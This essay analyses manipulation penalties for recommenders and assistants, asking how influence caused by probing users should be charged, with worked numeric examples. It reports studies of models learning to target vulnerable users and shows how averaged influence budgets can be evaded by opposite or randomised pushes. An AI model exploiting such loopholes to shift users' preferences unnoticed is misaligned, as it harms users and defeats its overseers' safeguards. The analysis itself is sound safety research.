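# Should an AI Be Penalised for Influence It Causes While Learning About Its Users?

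## Manipulation penalties and why an AI probes its users

A manipulation penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI system's objective for changes that the system causes in its users' preferences. It is for systems that serve the same person over a long period, such as chat assistants and recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees. Such a system can raise its score by learning what a user likes and supplying it, or by changing what the user likes. The penalty is meant to remove the incentive to change the user's preferences.

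To avoid shifting a user's preferences, the system needs to know how that user responds to its actions. If it doesn't know yet, one way to find out is to act and observe the response. An action taken at least partly to learn about the user is a probe, and some probes change what the user wants. Should the designer penalise the system for that change as for any other? Few papers address this question directly, but several give formulas from which one can work out an answer.

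### Why long-run reward favours changing the user

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe why recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement have an incentive to change users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because a platform may hold more content for one taste than for another, or people with a strong taste may click more than people with a mild one. A user who moves to an easier preference yields more engagement from then on, so training for high total engagement will tend to find actions that cause the move, even if nobody programs that aim. The engagement score includes no reward or penalty for the change itself, so a system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still score well as long as the user kept clicking.

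The usual mathematical model of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a single reward function that scores every step. Using a single reward function assumes that the person's wants never change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which adds the person's cognitive state, written θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The current state, the current θ and the AI's action jointly determine the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, so an action can change the world, the standard by which the person judges it, or both.

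The paper's simplest example involves a man called Bob and an AI that can, at each step, either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts in a natural cognitive state, in which he scores the content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and in that influenced state he scores each further showing at +100. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, the paper's term for the sum of Bob's scores, each taken from Bob as he is at that moment. Showing the content at every step gives a running total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although in his original state he would have wanted never to see the content.

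The example also shows why the model alone is not enough to determine which influence is wrong. Bob's natural reward function favours never showing the content and his influenced one favours always showing it, so no policy is best by both. The paper calls such a case normatively ambiguous. It adds that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, which is a problem for any penalty based only on the numbers.

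The same incentive arises beyond Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues study cases with two reward functions and a one-way, deterministic change from the first to the second. They prove that if the average reward attainable after the change exceeds the best average attainable without it, then influence is optimal under real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon only partly helps. Clickbait earns reward immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon can avoid it.

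There is evidence that ordinary use of AI shifts people's preferences even when nobody has asked the system to shift them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Personal conversations, but not non-personal ones, shifted participants towards AI and away from humans for discussing personal matters. In their shorter experiments, 70.1% of people who had just discussed an emotional experience with an AI chose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human stranger.

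Other shifts are brief. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults think through other people's dilemmas. Some talked with a chatbot instructed not to recommend a decision, while others read fixed AI-written text. Those who chatted reported value priorities tilted more towards personal interests than those who read, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared.

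Training on users' approval can produce something worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify and target them using cues about their character, while behaving properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. The result still matters for probing, because a system that learns who is easily influenced could, with a suitable penalty, use that knowledge to avoid influencing them instead of targeting them as this model did.

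### The penalised objective

In its simplest form the remedy is a subtraction:

objective = task value − λ × preference shift

Task value is whatever the AI is supposed to deliver, such as useful reading or engagement. The preference shift is the difference between what the user wants after the AI acts and what the user would have wanted under a baseline, which is a reference course of events such as the AI doing nothing. The choice of baseline can change the result substantially. The penalty weight λ is the amount subtracted from the AI's objective for each unit of shift. At λ = 0 the AI optimises task value alone, and at a very high λ it avoids almost anything that might change the user's preferences.

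How large λ must be depends on how often the penalty counts a shift. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob and his conversion is a shift of one unit. If the penalty counts the conversion once, λ must exceed 100 × (H − 2) over a horizon of H steps to remove the incentive to convert him, or 800 for ten steps. If the penalty counts it at every step he remains converted, a λ of 100 is enough at any horizon.

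Carroll and colleagues work out such a penalty in their 2022 recommender paper. They estimate how much engagement the items a user picks would have earned under the preferences the user had at the start, and under those the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They then train the recommender on a weighted sum of actual engagement and these two reference values. Adding the reference values has the same effect as subtracting the distance between each of them and actual engagement. With equal weights on the three terms, as in the experiments, the sum is equivalent, after rescaling, to actual engagement minus one third of each distance.

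In simulation, the penalty did much of what its designers hoped. Without it, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) achieved engagement of 7.49, but its choices were worth −0.08 when judged by the users' original preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the value by original preferences rose to 6.21. The paper describes the lost engagement as slight, though it is close to 30%. It also acknowledges that the environment was built to reward manipulation, and the users were again simulated, so the results demonstrate a mechanism but provide little evidence of its size on a real platform.

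### Learning what a user wants and learning how a user changes

To apply such a penalty before acting, a system must predict the shift each action would cause. That prediction depends on the user's preference dynamics, meaning how preferences change over time and in response to the AI's actions. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and their dynamics are known, and acknowledge that in practice a system would have to learn them. They think the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem of whose preferences should count remains even with full knowledge. But it also means that their analysis doesn't cover the downsides of learning the dynamics, which a system may do by probing its users.

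Learning a user's present preferences is often harmless. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, gives everyday examples. If the assistant doesn't know the user's general preference, it might ask whether they usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk. If it knows the preference but not the situation, it can ask whether the user is working on the screen now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it may do better to wait for another reading than to interrupt.

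However, the way an investigator asks about a preference can alter the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this effect. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent mortality rate, and they rank options differently when asked to choose, rate or price them. The paper concludes that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". If this is right, even a question blurs the line between observing a preference and influencing it, though a plainly worded question about blinds is presumably close to harmless.

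Preference dynamics are harder to learn, because there has to be a change to observe. A model from Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, brings this out. It represents a user's preferences by a vector p of length one and a recommended item by another such vector q. The user's liking for the item is the inner product p·q, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction. After the user consumes the item, the preference becomes

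new p = p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length one,

where the step size η measures how impressionable the user is. People drift towards what they like and away from what they dislike. The recommender learns about p by recommending something and recording the reaction, and that same recommendation moves p. Dean and Morgenstern accordingly have to identify the user's initial preferences while the act of observation is changing them.

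Now suppose η is unknown to the recommender. The formula implies that the recommender can learn η only by shifting the user's preference. An item the user feels nothing about has p·q = 0 and leaves p unchanged, whatever the value of η. An item that matches the user's taste exactly also leaves the direction of p unchanged. In either case, a highly impressionable user and a nearly immovable one would react identically the next time, so the recommender could not tell them apart.

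Field research on real readers follows the same logic. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) studies bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among a few options and learn from the payoffs. It reports that people's preferences change with what the system recommends, and that they change differently for heavy and light comic readers. To estimate these changes, it proposes that researchers show people fixed or randomised sequences of recommendations and record how their tastes change.

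A modeller can rule out influence on the user's preferences by assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an assistant repeatedly helps a human whose preference it must infer from the human's actions. The preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally in the adaptive setting, where this assumption is dropped.

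A system need not always cause the change itself. Records of how earlier users responded can stand in for a fresh experiment, and the 2022 recommender paper trained its model of users on past interactions. But records may not reveal how this particular user will respond, and a designer who needs to know that has to decide how the penalty should treat a probe. There are three main answers:

- Charge: under full charging, the agent pays for every expected preference shift, whatever the action was for.
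- Exempt: an exemption removes the penalty for a defined class of probes, such as those whose effects wear off, those the user has agreed to, or those whose influence the agent had no incentive to cause.
- Weigh: the agent pays for the shift but receives an information credit, an amount returned to it for what the probe reveals.

### A reading assistant with one probe

A small invented example lets us compare these answers numerically. A reading assistant chooses what one person reads each week. The person is equally likely to be resilient or impressionable, and the assistant does not know which. Both types may enjoy the same articles today, but they differ in their preference dynamics. The assistant can choose between two ordinary feeds, and before settling into a routine it can run a one-week probe of one-sided content.

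| One week of | Worth | Shift in a resilient user | Shift in an impressionable user | Reveals the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar feed | 5 | none | none | no |
| Varied feed | 8 | none | 1 unit | no |
| One-sided probe | 4 | 1 unit, which fades | 3 units, which last | yes, for certain |

The penalty weight λ is 8, and the penalty counts each shift once, in the week it happens. Ten ordinary weeks follow the probe. The worth of each feed stays the same even if the user's preferences change. The least realistic assumption is that the assistant learns nothing in ordinary weeks, since a real one would learn something from how people respond to the varied feed. With this assumption, the whole benefit of learning comes from the probe.

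The standard measure of that benefit is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after it has learned something rather than before. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) use this measure, which they credit to Howard (1966), to decide when a learning system should try an action that looks inferior. Information has value only if it could change a decision. The agent may learn that an option that looked second-best is really the best, or that the favourite is worse than the runner-up. In either case the gain is the difference in value between the option the agent switches to and the one it would otherwise have taken. The agent averages this gain over everything it might learn, then weighs the result against what it gives up by not taking the action that currently looks best.

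In an ordinary week with the penalty in force, the varied feed is worth 8 for a resilient user and 8 − 8 × 1 = 0 for an impressionable one. If the assistant does not know the user's type, the varied feed is worth 4 on average, so it chooses the familiar feed, which is worth 5. An assistant that knows the type gives resilient users the varied feed for 8 and impressionable users the familiar feed for 5, an average of 6.5. Knowing the type is therefore worth 1.5 a week, or 15 over the ten weeks. All of this gain comes from resilient users, who each gain 3 a week by switching from the familiar feed to the varied one. Impressionable users get the familiar feed either way, so learning that someone is impressionable earns nothing.

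In this example, the assistant benefits from knowing a user's type only because influence is penalised. When λ is between 0 and 3, it would give everyone the varied feed whatever their type, because even for an impressionable user that feed is worth at least as much as the familiar one. As λ rises from 3 to 6, the value of information rises from 0 to 1.5 a week, and it stays at that level for every higher λ, including the 8 used here. A large enough penalty therefore gives the assistant a reason to find out who is easily influenced by running a probe that itself influences users.

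The probe also gives the user a worse week, worth 4 instead of the 5 that the familiar feed would have brought. Over all eleven weeks, the assistant can expect a total of 4 + 65 = 69 with the probe and 55 without it, before subtracting any penalty for the shifts that the probe causes.

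## How the choice of baseline decides which probes are charged

The reading assistant's expected total, before any penalty, is 69 with the probe and 55 without it. Whether the probe remains worthwhile depends on how large a shift the penalty measures. The designer's choices of baseline and distance measure determine that size. The distance measure turns the difference between two sets of preferences into a number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which deals with agents that disturb their surroundings while doing a task, treats these as separate choices. Either choice can result in no penalty or a large penalty for a probe, even without a rule about exploration.

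### Measuring against an AI that does nothing

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on Dynamic Reward MDPs, define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI takes a "no operation" action at every step. A user's cognitive state θ follows some sequence over time. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these sequences when the AI follows the inaction policy. A policy influences the user if it produces any other distribution:

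P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction),

where H is the number of steps.

This definition does not depend on the AI's reasons for acting. The paper gives the example of an objective that rewards an AI only for acting unpredictably, so that the best policy is to act at random. If random behaviour changes the user's preferences differently than inaction would, the paper still counts the objective as creating an incentive for influence. By the same test, any probe that changes the user's preferences relative to inaction is influence, even if its only purpose is to learn. This includes a probe that only brings forward a change the user would have made next month, because the sequence of preferences is different.

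Carroll and colleagues also consider turning the definition into a strict constraint. The AI maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. In most of their examples, inaction is then the only optimal policy. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge when tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Under the constraint, the trainer doesn't nudge her.

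The reading assistant would be just as passive. The familiar feed shifts nobody, so it can serve as the baseline for doing nothing. The varied feed shifts impressionable users, and the assistant cannot tell who they are, so the constraint forbids both the varied feed and the probe. Everyone gets the familiar feed for eleven weeks, for a total of 55. Half of the users are resilient and could have had the better feed without any shift, but only the forbidden probe would identify them. A longer horizon makes no difference, because the constraint applies however large the later benefit. A penalty with the same baseline would at least let the assistant weigh the probe's influence against its benefit. The average shift is 2 units, so at λ = 8 the penalty is 16.

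The paper also proposes a more permissive use of the same baseline, in which the AI may influence the user as long as its policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the user could come to have. A probe could pass if the user would accept it both before and after it changed them. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes too, so the criterion would often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and inaction is the only policy that passes in the case of Bob and the conspiracy content.

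It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a system that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues list several reference points from research on social media: a reverse chronological feed, another recommender, random recommendations, or no platform at all. The choice can matter a lot. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. Ordinary service therefore already counts as influence if the baseline is no platform, whereas only departures from chronological order count if the baseline is a chronological feed.

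The designer must also decide when the imagined inaction begins. Research on side effects offers several options, the simplest of which is to compare the present with the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports that this comparison leads to interference, where the agent prevents changes it did not cause. A penalty of this kind on preference changes would give an assistant a reason to keep its user's tastes fixed.

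Another possible baseline is how things would be if the agent had never acted. This avoids penalising changes that would have happened anyway, but *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a further problem, called offsetting, in which an agent that has already had an effect gains by reversing it, whatever harm the reversal does. Suppose a probe interests someone in astronomy. The assistant would be penalised every week until that interest faded, so it could gain by putting the person off astronomy, which would be a second act of influence. Reversal isn't always bad, since a user might be glad to have a probe's effects undone, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes cases where offsetting is desirable from cases where it is not.

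The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalising one action several times and does not penalise inaction. The reading example follows the same convention. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If a probe creates a taste that appears a month later, a comparison made at the end of the week will miss it. To catch such effects, the designer has to project the results of both acting and doing nothing, then compare them at a later point, as the 2018 paper does.

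Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as the 2021 paper points out. Kanwal and Tran make a similar point about users whose preferences are already developing in a harmful way, for example through addiction. A do-nothing baseline would penalise an assistant both for finding out what helps such a user and for then helping.

### Measuring against random recommendations

People's tastes change even without a recommender, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) wanted a baseline that allowed for this. Ideally, they would have used data on how a person's preferences develop when the person can see all the available content and has full control over how to interpret it. No such data exist, so they used a recommender that chooses at random. Each of its slates (the items offered at one time) has the same mix of content as the whole catalogue. Random slates still affect people, but a random recommender cannot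 pick content for its effect on a particular user. Carroll and colleagues call the changes that occur under this recommender natural preference shifts.

The distance measure compares two valuations of the items the user actually picks. Write x for the picked item, u for the user's preferences at the time, and u_base for the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. Then

distance = sum over time of the expected value of (x·u − x·u_base).

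The distance is large when users like what they pick much more than their baseline selves would have. With u_start for the user's starting preferences and u_random for those that random slates would have produced, the paper's training objective is the sum over time of the expected value of

x·u + ν₁ (x·u_start) + ν₂ (x·u_random),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights.

The paper does not discuss probes, but its formula implies that some go unpenalised. If a recommender explores by showing exactly what the random recommender would show, its users develop just as they would under the baseline. The random-baseline term then penalises nothing except chance differences between a real user and the imagined counterpart, even when the exploration moves users a long way. In the paper's simulation, preferences are directions on a circle. Users start near 130°, and random slates alone draw many of them towards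 80°. The complete objective does penalise that movement, but only because it also includes the starting preferences.

Through unpenalised exploration, a recommender can learn which items a user picks from a broad selection and how the user's tastes drift on a mix of content. It can't learn how the user would respond to several weeks of one kind of content, which it needs to know before offering a concentrated feed. Choosing the kind of content by lottery would not exempt such a test from the penalty, because the random recommender used as the baseline gives every user a representative mix, while a lottery gives each user a concentrated slate. The two can match on average across users and still affect each user quite differently.

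The random baseline also depends on the catalogue. If most of the available articles are angry, a random selection will make some readers angrier, and that change will count as natural under the penalty. Whoever fills the catalogue therefore has some control over which influence is penalised.

The reading example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a random recommender would show the varied feed, and all shifts lie in the same direction. For an impressionable user, the baseline now includes a shift of 1 unit over the week. The familiar feed causes 1 unit less shift than the baseline, and the probe causes 2 units more. For a resilient user, only the probe causes any shift. The table gives the average charge over the two types of user at λ = 8.

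| One week of | Charge with a do-nothing baseline | Charge with a random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar feed | 0 | 4 |
| Varied feed | 4 | 0 |
| One-sided probe | 16 | 12 |

The random baseline slightly reduces the penalty for the probe, but its larger effect is to remove the reason for running it. The varied feed is now worth 8 for both types, while the familiar feed is worth 5 for a resilient user and 5 − 8 = −3 for an impressionable one. The assistant therefore gives everyone the varied feed, and learning a user's type is worth nothing. This happens because the random baseline no longer counts the influence that the probe was meant to help avoid.

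Carroll and colleagues tested their objective on simulated users in 2022. They began with a log of 10,000 trajectories, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 of them to train a model of the users. This model was a small transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. It learned from the log how preferences change, but the researchers supplied the rule linking preferences to choices. They then trained recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, some directly on the simulated users and others only on the learned model. The results below come from running all the recommenders on the simulated users.

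| | True users, no penalty | True users, penalty | Learned model, no penalty | Learned model, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Value by starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Value by random-baseline preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |

When the recommender was trained on the true users, the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this score, which is the sum of the three rows above it. The rise therefore shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the users were better off.

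The result from the learned model matters more for probing. A recommender that did all its trial and error in simulation scored 15.52, almost as much as one that trained on users directly. But the model was learned from a log of earlier interactions with users. Half of the log came from a policy that picked at random among slates dominated by one kind of content, and the other half included such slates a fifth of the time. The log therefore contained many of the concentrated experiments that a recommender would be penalised for, but the penalty did not cover them because they took place before it applied.

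The learned model was also better at ranking recommenders than at measuring their effects. For the unpenalised recommender trained in simulation, it estimated a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. It estimated the value under random-baseline preferences as positive (1.48), when it was actually negative (−1.83). A correct ranking is enough to choose the safer of two recommenders, but a designer weighing a probe's harm against its benefits needs to know the size of the harm, which the model underestimated here.

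Later researchers have criticised the objective and left the problem of learning open. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined an idealised version, which judges the AI's actions by a user's natural preferences, meaning those the user would have had without the AI. They describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does not pursue it and would be miserable if he did. Derek would keep this ambition without the AI, so an AI following the objective would push him into poetry and keep him there. In another of their examples, the same objective favours clickbait. A penalty based on natural preferences can therefore still reward influence that moves people away from them.

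*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models users whose profiles change with what they see and includes harm in the recommender's objective. It analyses policies in a steady state, after the early adjustments are over. Probes arise when a system learns while it recommends, which the paper describes as a challenging open problem, particularly because preferences keep changing.

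*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured an AI's influence on real people. It randomly assigned participants to versions of an AI that sought or avoided a relationship with them, and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions. The researchers varied the strength of this tendency by adjusting the model's internal activity, so they could estimate how the effect grew with that strength. Comparing the two versions uses one kind of AI as the baseline for another, so it measures how far apart the two left people, not how far either moved them from where they would have been with no AI.

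### A budget for influence, and pushes that cancel out

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence instead of a price. Their constraint, called bounded influence, compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, which they leave open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. At each time t, the constraint measures

Δ(t) = d(expected θ at time t under π, expected θ at time t under π₀),

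where θ now stands for the person's preference state and d is a distance. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ_max.

Under the cumulative budget, unlike the stepwise baseline, a lasting shift uses up budget at every step it lasts. In the reading example, if the assistant moves an impressionable user by 3 units in the first of eleven weeks, the shift uses 33 units of the budget. The same shift in the final week uses 3. A resilient user's shift of 1 unit uses only 1 if it is gone by the following week. The budget therefore charges most for lasting shifts caused by early probes, which are also the most useful probes because the assistant has longer to act on what it learns.

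As written, the formula for δ_max limits how far the user may be from the baseline at any given time, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The formula therefore treats a sudden jump and a slow drift the same when they reach the same distance.

A more serious problem for probes comes from the order of the calculation. The formula first averages preferences and then measures the distance between the averages, so opposite pushes can cancel. Kanwal and Tran do not discuss this consequence.

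Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both have views at 0 on some question and would stay there under the baseline. The AI runs an experiment that moves Ana to +3 and Ben to −3. Their average is still 0, so Δ is 0. The experiment uses none of the budget and stays within any per-step limit, and this would be true even if the pushes were a hundred times larger. Δ is also 0 if the AI pushes only Ana and tosses a coin to choose the direction, because her expected view before the toss is 0, even though she is certain to end up 3 units away.

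A different choice of d would not help, because the averaging happens before d is applied. The 2024 definition of influence does count the coin toss as influence, since it compares whole distributions, and a distribution split between +3 and −3 differs from one concentrated at 0. But that definition only determines whether there was influence, so it can't be used to set the size of a penalty.

This gap would matter in practice because balanced experiments are a good way to learn. After the experiment, Ana and Ben are 6 units apart, which makes the effect easier to detect than if the AI had pushed one user and left the other alone. An AI that gains from information would therefore have a reason to choose balanced experiments under this constraint.

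The reading assistant could make its one-sided probe lean left for half of each type of user and right for the other half. A penalty based on the average shift would then be zero, so the assistant would compare 69 with 55 and run the probe. Every impressionable user would still have a lasting shift of 3 units.

The obvious fix is to measure the distance between each user's preferences and what that user would have wanted under the baseline, then average those distances. Ana and Ben each contribute 3, so the average is 3. In the reading example, the average returns to 2 units and the charge to 16.

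This repair requires knowing how each user would have turned out under the other policy, which nobody can observe because each person lives through only one course of events. Estimating the difference between two averages requires less, since a company can randomly assign users to two groups and compare them. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues estimate the missing course with a model that infers a user's starting preferences from later behaviour and then simulates that user under random slates. Their log contained no true examples of the same user under both policies for the model to learn from. When they tested these estimates in simulation, the model generally did somewhat worse than on its other prediction tasks.

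Random changes in a user's views add to the difficulty. Suppose Ana's view moves up or down by 1 unit each week at random, even when the AI does nothing. A simulated Ana's view also moves at random, independently of the real Ana's. After one week their views match half the time and differ by 2 units the other half, for an average distance of 1, so the measure would penalise an AI that had done nothing. To avoid this, the designer has to subtract the expected background difference or use the same chance events in both courses, which requires knowing which changes were due to chance.

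The distances must also not cancel out across users. The 2022 measure is calculated separately for each user, so it would register a push that made Ana and Ben each fonder of what they were shown. But if the recommender puts a third user off the items it shows them, that user values the items less than their baseline self would have, so their result is negative and offsets someone else's positive one. Taking the absolute value for each user would prevent this.

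Even then, an average can hide a large effect on a small group, such as the vulnerable 2% of simulated users in the experiments of Williams and colleagues. If an AI moves 2 users in 100 by 3 units each and doesn't move the rest, the average distance is 0.06 units. A limit on the average could easily allow that, so a designer who wants to protect those two users needs a separate limit for each user.

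## Charging all influence, whatever its purpose

Full charging makes no exception for probes, so the agent runs one only if

value of information > lost service + λ × expected shift.

Lost service is how much worse the probe serves the user than the best alternative. In the reading example it is 1, and the expected shift averages 2 units across the two types of user. At λ = 8, lost service plus the penalty for influence is 1 + 8 × 2 = 17, which is more than the 15 gained from knowing the user's type over the following ten weeks. The assistant therefore does not probe, and everyone gets the familiar feed.

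The result depends on how long the assistant expects to serve the user. Knowing the user's type is worth 1.5 a week, but the assistant incurs the penalty for the probe only once. Over twelve weeks the knowledge is worth 18, so the assistant probes.

### Planning with the penalty inside the objective

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and updates these probabilities as it observes more. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that the optimal policy for such an agent chooses actions both for the reward they yield and for the information they provide, because the agent can use that information to gain more reward later. The agent needs no separate bonus for exploring. Full charging keeps this method of planning and changes only the reward:

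score of an action = worth now − λ × expected shift now + expected score of the best plan after updating.

The agent works backwards from the last week. In the reading example, each later week scores 5 if the assistant has not probed and 6.5 on average if it has. The penalty lowers the score for probing, but it is also the reason that knowing the user's type raises later scores.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that the value of information is never negative. An optimal decision maker can always ignore what it has learned, so the information alone can't leave it worse off. But running a probe to get that information can, because the probe also has other effects.

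The same reasoning applies if the probe identifies the type correctly only 80% of the time. After a result of "resilient", the varied feed would score 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. After a result of "impressionable", the assistant would stay with the familiar feed and score 5. The average is 5.7, so the probe's result is worth 0.7 a week instead of 1.5, and the assistant would need 25 weeks ahead of it to make up for the 17 points lost by probing. If the probe were right no more than 62.5% of the time, its result would be worth nothing, because the varied feed would score at most 5 even after a result of "resilient" and the assistant would have no reason to switch.

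*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar rule, under which an agent learns how well an action worked only if it incurs a fixed query cost, for example because a human has to judge the outcome. An optimal agent queries when the expected value of the observation exceeds the cost. In the simplest version of the problem, it queries for a while and then stops for good, since each step without a query leaves it with the same knowledge and less time to use it. By the same argument, an assistant that is going to probe should do so early.

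In their setting, a query takes an amount of money or effort that the agent knows in advance, and it does not alter what the agent is measuring. Probing a user can alter the preferences being measured, and the penalty for a probe depends on the user's preference dynamics, which may be what the agent is trying to learn.

### How a higher penalty can make the agent start probing

In the reading example, raising λ first makes the assistant more willing to probe, then less willing. Between λ = 3 and λ = 6, each extra unit of λ adds 5 to the value of knowing the type over ten weeks. It adds only 1.5 to the loss from probing, because the assistant would otherwise have shown the varied feed that week and been penalised for half a unit of shift on average. Above λ = 6, the value of knowing the type stays at 15, while the loss from probing rises by 2 for each unit of λ.

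| λ | Value of knowing the type | Cost of the probe | What the assistant does | Average shift over eleven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7 | Varied feed for everyone | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | Varied feed for everyone | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.5 | Varied feed for everyone | 5.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | Probes, then picks a feed by type | 2 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | Indifferent between probing and the familiar feed | 2 or 0 |
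| 8 | 15 | 17 | Familiar feed for everyone | 0 |

The assistant probes only when λ is between about 5.4 and 7. At lower values, knowing the user's type would change too little to justify a probe, and at higher values the penalty for probing is too large.

As λ increases, willingness to probe rises and then falls, but the total influence in the last column never rises. Raising λ cannot increase total influence under any penalty of this form. Suppose one plan is best at some value of λ, and another plan causes more influence. Raising λ increases the second plan's penalty more than the first's, so the second cannot become the better plan.

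The probe can therefore either reduce or increase the influence on users. When λ is between 5.4 and 6, the assistant would otherwise show the varied feed for all eleven weeks, so the probe reduces the expected shift from 5.5 units to 2. When λ is between 6 and 7, the assistant would otherwise show the familiar feed, so the probe raises the expected shift from 0 to 2.

The band also depends on how many weeks follow the probe. With eight or fewer, the assistant will not probe at any λ. With 52, it will probe at any λ from about 3.3 to 38.5. A penalty that stops the assistant from probing short-term users can therefore fail to stop it from probing long-term ones. Charging for a lasting shift every week it lasts, instead of once, would reduce this difference.

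### The case for charging probes in full

In their 2022 recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues came close to penalising all influence. Their objective penalises any shift that the designer has not listed as safe, a choice they describe as risk-averse. They acknowledge that such a list is unlikely to be complete, so the objective will also penalise some harmless policies. They don't discuss probes, but one could argue for penalising those too, because influence matters to the user whatever its purpose, nobody has to verify the agent's motives, and the agent can still run probes that are worth the penalty.

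The first premise is plausible as far as it goes. The probe leaves an impressionable reader 3 units from where they would otherwise have been, and the change is no smaller because the assistant was trying to learn something. There is also evidence that how manipulative a conversation looks poorly predicts how much it changes someone. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and some used the participant's personal profile. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

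The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Of the nine resulting measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs had changed, and that correlation was weak (0.137). A penalty based on manipulative tactics could therefore miss a lot of influence that a penalty based on effects would count.

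However, the premise shows only that a probe's influence should count, not that all influence should count equally. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* illustrates this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless gas. Adjusting λ doesn't solve the problem, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low one allows the toxic process.

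A penalty on the size of preference shifts has the same weakness. It penalises an assistant more for a trial lesson that gives someone a strong interest in music than for one that leaves them slightly more suspicious of their friends. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that influence can be the main purpose of a system such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The second premise concerns enforcement. If the designer exempts actions taken to learn, the agent gains by presenting its influence as learning, and somebody has to determine the purpose of each action. Penalising all influence avoids this problem, but somebody must then check the agent's predictions of how much each action will influence users. That may still be easier than checking motives, because a researcher can compare the predicted influence with what users report afterwards.

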